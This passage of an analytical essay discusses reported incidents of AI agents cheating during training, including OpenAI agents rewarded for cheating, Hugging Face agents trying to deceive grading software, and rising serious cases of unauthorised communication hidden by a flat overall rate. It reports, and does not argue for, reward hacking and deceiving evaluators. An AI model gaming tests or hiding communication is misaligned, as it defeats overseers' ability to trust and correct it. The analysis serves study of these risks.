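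The attack does not refute Pope's main claim, however, which is that developers can avoid much bad behaviour by not rewarding it. OpenAI had rewarded its agents for cheating, so if Pope is right, something like the attack was to be expected. A commenter objected in 2023 that this advice amounts to telling developers to use a perfect reward, and OpenAI's report gives that objection some support. The company says it patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it observed, but that it struggles to ensure agents can solve every task as intended because its training runs are so large and its infrastructure is faulty. The incident therefore makes it matter less whether training is an adversary and more whether a developer can keep rewards for bad behaviour rare enough.

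The incidents also don't show how a model with larger goals would behave. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they mostly tried to deceive the software they thought would grade it. That is poor evidence of whether a model would hide a long-term plan from people, or whether existing limits would stop it.

According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to find out whether such behaviour emerges suddenly. If it develops gradually, developers are more likely to see mild failures before severe ones. OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs behind the attack, which suggests a gradual change. But the overall rate of unauthorised communication barely moved while serious cases rose sharply, so a developer who watched only the overall rate would have had no warning.
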